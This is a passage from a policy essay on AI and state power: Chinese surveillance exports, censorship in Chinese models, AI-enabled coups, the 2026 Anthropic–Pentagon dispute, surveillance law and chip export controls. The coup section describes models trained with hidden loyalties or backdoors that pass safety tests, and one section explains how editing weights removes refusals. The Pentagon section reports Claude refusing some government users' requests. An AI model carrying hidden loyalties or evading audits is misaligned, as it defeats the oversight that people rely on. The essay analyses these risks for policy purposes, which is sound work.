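Some of these systems also do less than their sellers promise, though that may not matter to a ruler who mainly wants to frighten protesters. Huawei said its cameras had cut crime by 46 per cent in the parts of Kenya they covered. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin, in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), pointed out that Kenya's police had recorded a much smaller fall in crime in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa.

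Demand seems to mostly explain which governments buy and when, while supply explains why so many buy from China and perhaps how cheaply. If Chinese companies stopped exporting, some poorer governments would have to wait or pay more, but few would have to go without.

### Censorship inside exported models

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. If a company trains one model for customers at home and abroad, these rules may also affect what users in other countries see, whether or not the Chinese government intended this.

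In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics, including protests, dissidents and Taiwan, to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. None of the non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain all of it.

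When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. One Chinese model instead gave a false answer, describing Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao.

In a more revealing test, described in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government.

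| Developer of the models | Refusals when set in China | When set in a foreign democracy | When set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Chinese models are clearly most careful about China. For people elsewhere, the middle column matters more. The Chinese models would refuse to help someone organise a petition in Atlanta about a quarter of the time, while the American ones never would. The Chinese models also refused to help organise pro-government campaigns (54 per cent) more often than they refused to help express opposition to the government (42 per cent). Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors worried more about people gathering than about people complaining. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation caused the pattern.

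How much of this reaches foreign users depends on the language and the model. NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. *R1dacted* (2025) found that QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and gave details when asked whether China violates human rights.

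Foreign customers don't seem to mind the censorship in Chinese AI much. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies have shown they can compete abroad despite it. That makes sense, since a Brazilian bank that wants a chatbot rarely needs it to discuss Tiananmen Square.

### What changes when others retrain the models

Some censorship comes from filters that a company runs on its own service, which don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The rest is in the weights, which others can alter. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics and published the result.

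Retraining and similar edits can remove most refusals. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put 113 sensitive questions in Chinese to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and another AI model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to 4, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language report on tests of the Qwen models. Interpretic publishes the edited model, so it has an interest in the result, and it has not named the model that judged the answers.

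Censorship may or may not survive distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older one's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model's output denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while output from a model distilled from it acknowledged the camps. The outcome probably depends on whether the training answers touched on politics.

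A model can keep a political slant after it has been edited to stop refusing questions. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested a Qwen model that others had edited in this way. It now answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese. Ko found that a four-sentence instruction was enough to reverse its answer on Taiwan.

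A model from the American company Nvidia showed the same slant. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, it gave "yes" a 91 per cent probability if the question was in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but only 6 per cent if it was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. One likely reason is the text available for training. In 740,000 web documents, passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A government that controls what people publish in a language can therefore influence foreign AI without exporting any models.

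Beijing's censorship, though, is of little use to a foreign autocrat. A president in Kampala has little need to hide what happened in Tiananmen Square, but he may want a model that won't discuss his relatives' finances. The methods that remove one government's censorship from a model can also add another's, and they work on American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. Open-weight models may help such a ruler more by censoring cheaply and capably than by spreading Chinese propaganda.

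### Standards and international rules

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, sets technical standards, which are agreed descriptions of how products should work. Countries don't have to follow them, but poorer ones often adopt them as policy, which gives an advantage to companies whose products already comply. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for face recognition and city surveillance.

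Huawei and its Chinese partners also asked the ITU to work on a new design for the internet's basic protocols, known as New IP, which critics feared would give governments more control over users. The proposal stalled after Western governments and internet engineers opposed it. Even an adopted standard may change little, because police can misuse a camera whatever format its video is in. Standards can help Chinese companies win contracts, but there is little evidence that they have made any government more repressive.

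The Chinese government describes its exports and diplomacy as help for countries that richer ones have left behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, asks AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, rejects exclusive blocs and calls for developing countries to have a larger say. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping developing countries build up their AI, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, accuses the United States of using fear and doubt to turn other countries against Chinese models.

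American companies compete with Chinese ones for the same customers, and American warnings about Chinese products also help them compete. Ninsiima (2026), in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, notes that China is Africa's largest bilateral creditor, and governments that need digital infrastructure can't wait for a seller with no political interests. But a supplier's promise to obey local law doesn't protect people where that law lets the police watch the opposition, and a supplier that respects the government's sovereignty there ends up helping the government.

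### Why surveillance spreads more easily than the bomb

States with nuclear weapons have mostly tried to stop others from getting them, and with good reason, since each new nuclear state is one more that they can't easily threaten. In 1959 the Soviet Union went back on a promise to give China, then its ally, a sample atomic bomb. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales.

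Selling surveillance technology carries no such risk. Uganda can't use Kampala's camera network against China, and Huawei earns money from installing and maintaining it. Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison, because companies compete to sell reactors abroad. But a country that buys a reactor normally has to accept international inspections, while no international inspectors check whose faces the police put on a watchlist.

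The seller doesn't need a decisive lead in AI either. China became the largest exporter of surveillance AI while American companies led in the most advanced language models, because foreign police wanted something affordable that worked well enough. Keeping that American lead for another decade would not by itself take those customers away.

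## Could AI weaken democratic safeguards at home?

A democracy that led the world in AI could also use it against its own citizens. Safeguards such as courts, elections and a free press work mostly because an elected leader, like a dictator, needs many helpers.

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, an order he did not carry out. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

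A coup needs the cooperation of officials as well as soldiers. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, seized Berlin with several thousand armed men who obeyed him. But civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers went on a general strike. Kapp gave up within five days. AI could probably do the work of the officials who refused to help Kapp well before it could replace his soldiers.

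Suppose a plot fails if anyone involved refuses to take part or warns the press, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. A plot that needs 500 people would succeed less than once in a hundred attempts, but one that needs 10 would succeed nine times in ten. In reality, one refusal is rarely enough to stop a plot, and people are more willing to refuse when others do, but needing fewer people would still help the plotters.

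A million people would each decide whether to obey an order, but a million copies of one AI model would mostly respond in the same way. If the model obeyed an illegal order, no copy would refuse, but if its developers had trained it to refuse such orders, people plotting to seize power could lose their whole workforce at once. Much therefore depends on who decides what the model will refuse.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

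*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways a few people could take over a country, even an established democracy.

The most visible way AI could weaken democratic safeguards is by being loyal to one leader. A president could order ministries and the armed forces to replace staff with AI systems that follow his instructions, and could defend each step as a way to save money or keep up with China. He would need AI that could do the jobs of people who might refuse his orders, the authority to install it, and a legislature that didn't require the systems to put the law above his orders. Legislators would have some warning, because someone would have to specify whose orders a military robot follows.

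Hidden loyalties would give much less warning. A model might pass its tests despite being secretly trained to serve the head of the company that made it, or a foreign spy agency. The plotters would need access to the model's training, and the tests would have to be too weak to detect their tampering. The model would also have to be widely used, especially by the armed forces. If AI systems trained their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

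Researchers have built simple versions of AI models with hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. Loyalty to a person would be more complicated to plant than a flaw in code, but an outside auditor who can only chat with a model is unlikely to catch either.

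The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the best AI for themselves. A company's leaders might withhold a new model, use it to plan a takeover and have it break into military networks. They would need a large lead over every other project, including those the government could turn to for help, and they would need to hide their actions from colleagues. Recursive improvement would make both easier, because their lead would grow and AI would take over the work of researchers who might have objected.

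Davidson and his co-authors recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. These safeguards would work only if someone could impose them on the most powerful people in the country. The United States faced a similar difficulty with the atomic bomb.

### What the bomb did to the American presidency

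After the war, Congress decided civilians should control the bomb. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a commission of five civilians took over the Army's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947. The president chose the commissioners, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of both houses supervised their work.

The programme remained secretive under civilian control. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of their material. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no access to government documents. Anyone who disclosed it to harm the United States could face the death penalty. During the war, secrecy had kept even the vice-president, Harry Truman, from learning what the Manhattan Project was really for until Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

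The US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped on Japan without his express permission. A 1948 policy paper left the decision with the president, and long-range missiles later meant that a president might have only minutes to make it. Today no one else has to agree to a launch. The secretary of defence cannot veto it, and officers can refuse the order only if it is illegal.

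In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argued that the atomic bomb changed the whole presidency. In his account, presidents learned from the Manhattan Project that they could run enormous programmes without telling the public or most of Congress, and a man who could destroy the world on his own authority came to seem entitled to decide lesser matters alone. Elaine Scarry went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. She reasoned that a government has to persuade Congress to declare a conventional war and soldiers to keep fighting it, but can wage a nuclear war without persuading either. The argument about AI is similar, except that automated staff, rather than missiles, would remove the need to persuade people.

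Some of the history fits the idea that nuclear weapons expanded presidential power. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking for a declaration. But presidents also took great powers in wartime before the bomb existed. Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court, and Roosevelt interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent.

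The usual reply to Wills and Scarry is that elections and courts survived. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills in the middle of the Korean War. Richard Nixon could have ordered a nuclear strike on any day of his presidency, yet he surrendered the Watergate tapes when the Court ordered him to, and resigned about two weeks after the ruling. Several presidents since have lost elections and left office.

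The American experience with nuclear weapons is reassuring about the bomb but less so about AI, because nuclear weapons are nearly useless against a domestic opposition. They could not have helped Nixon find out which of his officials were talking to reporters, for example. They therefore never tested how American institutions would cope with a president who had a tool that was useful against domestic opponents.

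Gibbons points out that Americans have questioned the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use them first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the present arrangement. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to authorize a nuclear strike.

Gibbons compares sole authority to AI executives' power to release a model. The comparison fits the concentration of power better than the checks on it. An AI executive has no constitutional authority, and a board, a court or a regulator can in principle overrule him. In practice, his staff may be a more important check. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees used their power to bring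 Altman back, but they could have used it against him, and they would have less of it if AI did their work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government publicly disputed who should set limits on military AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

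The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

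On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

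Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk on 4 March. The same day, the official negotiating with Amodei emailed him a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

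The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

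In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the president's order and Hegseth's boycott were also unlawful. The government's whole rationale, set out in a four-page memorandum, was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't do this, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but not that it may punish one for its opinions.

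The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the Pentagon much more benefit of the doubt in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would do what it needed.

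In Lin's account, the same incidents look less serious. In the refusals the government cited most, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to another contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But Katsas was also concerned about the future. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him on the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". Anthropic has no access to installed models, but it trains each new one, so it could still manipulate the design before installation. The Pentagon's own tests before installation partly address that fear.

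The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law was not about "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's deliberations points to different threats. The dissent's reading seems better. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" are odd descriptions of a limit written into the supplier's contract, although the statute's next phrase, "otherwise manipulate", is broad enough to give the majority some support.

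For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling against the wider measures was still in effect in late September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

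### Who should set the limits?

The core of the government's case is that voters chose Donald Trump and can choose someone else next time, but they can't vote out Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. That argument would hold under any president. Armed forces also need to know that their tools will work. The Pentagon's negotiator said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company during an operation to request an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, it is an alarming way to fight a war, and it would be worse with a dozen suppliers. Concerns about AI executives holding too much power also apply to an executive who can decide what an army may do.

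The government also argued that Anthropic's concerns were unfounded. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also said it didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have caused it few problems apart from arguments about what they covered.

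The argument for Anthropic's side is that "all lawful uses" includes anything Congress hasn't yet thought to forbid. The executive's lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. The National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' telephone calls for years, and judges on a secret court repeatedly approved it. The public found out in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the documents, which an AI system doing his job probably would not have done. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law the agency relied on had never allowed the programme.

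Both sides have a point, but neither a secretary of war nor a chief executive is the right person to settle it. The principle that elected officials should decide is a good argument for having Congress write the rules, but a weaker one for letting a department set the limits on its own surveillance of the people who elect the president it answers to.

A supplier's contract is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude and could not see how officials used it. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. The larger effect may be on what other companies build. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment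 for refusing Pentagon demands. A model trained to refuse to help with a coup could still meet the Pentagon's demand that it be available for all lawful uses. But developers who watched Anthropic lose its contracts, partly because Claude sometimes refused government users, have a reason to build in as few refusals as possible.

### What existing and proposed law would stop

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. It limits how the government gets information much more than what agencies do with information they already have. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose this protection for records they hand to a bank or a telephone company. In 2018 it made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location, so police now usually need a warrant to get them from the phone company.

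Agencies can often buy similar data instead. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it had bought phone-location data and searched the American part of it without a warrant five times in two and a half years. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

Suppose an agency wanted to search data it had bought on all 270 million American adults for signs of disloyalty. If an analyst needed an hour for each person, checking everyone once a year would take about 135,000 full-time analysts, more than the Stasi employed. If a language model could do it for 10 cents a person, it would cost $27 million, much less than one fighter jet. The shortage of analysts has protected Americans' privacy more than most of them realise, and no law offers the same protection. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records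 of how people exercise their right to free speech, but it exempts authorised law enforcement.

Autonomous weapons are even less regulated. The Pentagon's directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it is a department policy that the secretary can change without asking Congress.

Europe has stricter rules, but with a large exception for national security. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and usually requires police to get approval from a judge or an independent authority before using live face recognition in public. But it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, does not cover national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, so long as those activities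 respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

European spy agencies are still subject to human rights law despite these exceptions. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. But a government that wanted to misuse AI would probably claim a national security purpose, which the AI Act does not cover.

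The newest American measures target companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Good auditors might find a hidden loyalty in a model if the companies let them examine its weights and training data.

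*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals from members of Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could make it harder for executives to keep a powerful model to themselves. But the Commerce Department answers to the president. A president who wanted a company to drop its restrictions could threaten to block its next model, which would hurt the company more than losing a Pentagon contract.

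| Safeguard | Who has to comply | Would it stop misuse by the government itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | US government | Partly. It limits searches but hardly touches the analysis of data that agencies hold or buy |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies | In policing, often. In national security, no |
| Council of Europe convention | States that join | Only weakly, because they can exempt national security |
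| White House Accord | Companies that signed | No |
| Pending US bills | AI developers | Mostly no, and they would give the executive more power over developers |
| A supplier's contract terms | The government, as a customer | Only until it finds another supplier |

None of these safeguards would reliably stop a government that decided to use AI against its opponents. The strongest are the ones a court can enforce against the government, but their largest gaps are where AI makes the most difference.

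### Amodei's limits for democracies

Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would completely ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. As an example of a gap in the law, he says the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. This was pointless when nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil-liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

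He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that too few people would have "fingers on the button", so he suggests closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

The ban on mass surveillance is the easier of these to turn into law, though Congress would have to define "mass surveillance". Police who search one suspect's messages with a warrant should be free to use AI to read them. A workable rule might require an agency to get a court's permission before using AI to analyse personal data about large numbers of people it doesn't suspect of anything, however it got the data. Inspectors who report to Congress would need to see the agency's records, since the people under surveillance wouldn't know to complain.

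Nuclear practice offers a partial model for controlling AI weapons. The president alone can order a launch, but two officers must act together to fire a land-based missile. A law could require several people, including some the president can't dismiss, to approve any use of armed drones inside the country. Officials would object that this is too slow, as defenders of the president's sole launch authority do, and they might be right in a war against another state's drones. But searching citizens' messages doesn't involve the time pressure of a missile attack, so a judge would have time to review an application overnight.

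## Which policies follow from the comparison?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons have taken four policies from nuclear history. A coalition of democracies could stay ahead of its rivals, as the United States and its allies tried to do in the Cold War. Governments could control chips as they control plutonium, run a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, or put the most dangerous work under international control. A government can't easily do all four at once, because China would have little reason to accept the winner's inspectors if it were losing a race to superintelligence.

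### A coalition that stays ahead

Amodei set out the coalition policy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. It would use the resulting military superiority to pressure its adversaries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the deal than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

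He compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The programme won friends and led to the creation of the IAEA, but it also helped some countries move towards building a bomb. The Canadian reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test used American heavy water. A coalition that handed out model weights would run a similar risk. It could avoid that risk by keeping the models on its own servers and selling access, though its partners would then depend on it completely.

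In his 2026 essay, Amodei keeps the strategy but proposes a different use for the lead. If autocracies couldn't get enough chips for a few years, democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is in no state's interest, even the likely winner's. They start with the game that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, then correct its payoffs twice. Higher numbers are better for the state.

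| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that a lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

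The first correction lowers the value of a mutual race, because haste makes several disasters more likely, including a preventive war and the loss of control over AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable AI stays within the range developers know how to handle. Developers need to be able to stop when tests show that the AI is about to leave that range. A state that is racing can't stop, so the tests are of little use to it.

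The second correction lowers the value of racing alone. A state might need an enormous lead to dominate its rivals, and they could steal its models before it gained that lead. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the best-funded foreign spies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only barely true. In the last column, a state that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races, so a government worried that its rival will race would still race.

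Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that an American race makes a Chinese race more likely. The paper uses its numbers only to rank outcomes, but if they were treated as amounts, and an American race made a Chinese one certain, racing would be worth 1 in the last column. Holding back would be worth 3 if China also held back and 0 if it didn't, so it would be better if the chance of China racing anyway was below two in three. Even with the racing advocates' own numbers, holding back would be better if that chance was below one in three. The paper doesn't cover what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

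### Is China racing?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung returned to the question with Matthew Rendall in October 2026. Their paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warns that the United States could lose a race, start a war by racing, or win and lose control of the superintelligence it built. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, because AI research is much less secret than the nuclear arms race was and Chinese officials don't publicly talk about beating America to it. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people linked to the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if Washington believes the story.

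There is also some evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate aim was superintelligence, and DeepSeek has said for years that it wants to build AGI. These are company ambitions rather than a state programme, but the United States has no state programme to build superintelligence either. Sceptics who conclude from the lack of a state programme that China isn't racing would have to conclude the same about the United States, even though American companies are moving about as fast as they can.

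In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies. He thinks an agreement with China would also make the companies behave better, and recent US policymaking offers some support for this. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on government review of new models, saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way. The version he signed on 2 June only asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

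The coalition that the United States has built so far also includes non-democracies. Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and minerals, admitted Qatar and the United Arab Emirates the following month. Both are monarchies with money and cheap energy. Admitting them makes sense for a coalition meant to stay ahead of China, but Amodei argued for letting one side win because the winners would be democracies.

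### Treating chips like fissile material

Export controls on chips are the policy governments have copied most directly from nuclear practice. Nuclear export controls have worked slowly and imperfectly. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, stole designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons, while Libya gave up its programme.

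The United States introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was nearly as powerful as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it to China legally until the government extended the controls to cover it a year later. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

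In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the government collects its share as a tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China. No government allows plutonium sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. The deal makes sense only if officials think chips are valuable goods with some military use, which is a reasonable view but far from Amodei's.

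In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export-control agency, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. American reluctance to sell doesn't seem to be the main reason. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But in January Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying H200s unless they had to.

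### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Unless the buyer's parent company is American, exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

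The threshold for "a lot" is 12 million units of a performance measure on which one H200 scores about 15,800, or about 760 H200s. If those chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed in the number format commonly used for training, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore makes it very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but it is less effective at restricting the running of models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together only if their owners have linked them to work as one. Twenty unlinked data centres could each stay under the limit while running copies of a Chinese model.

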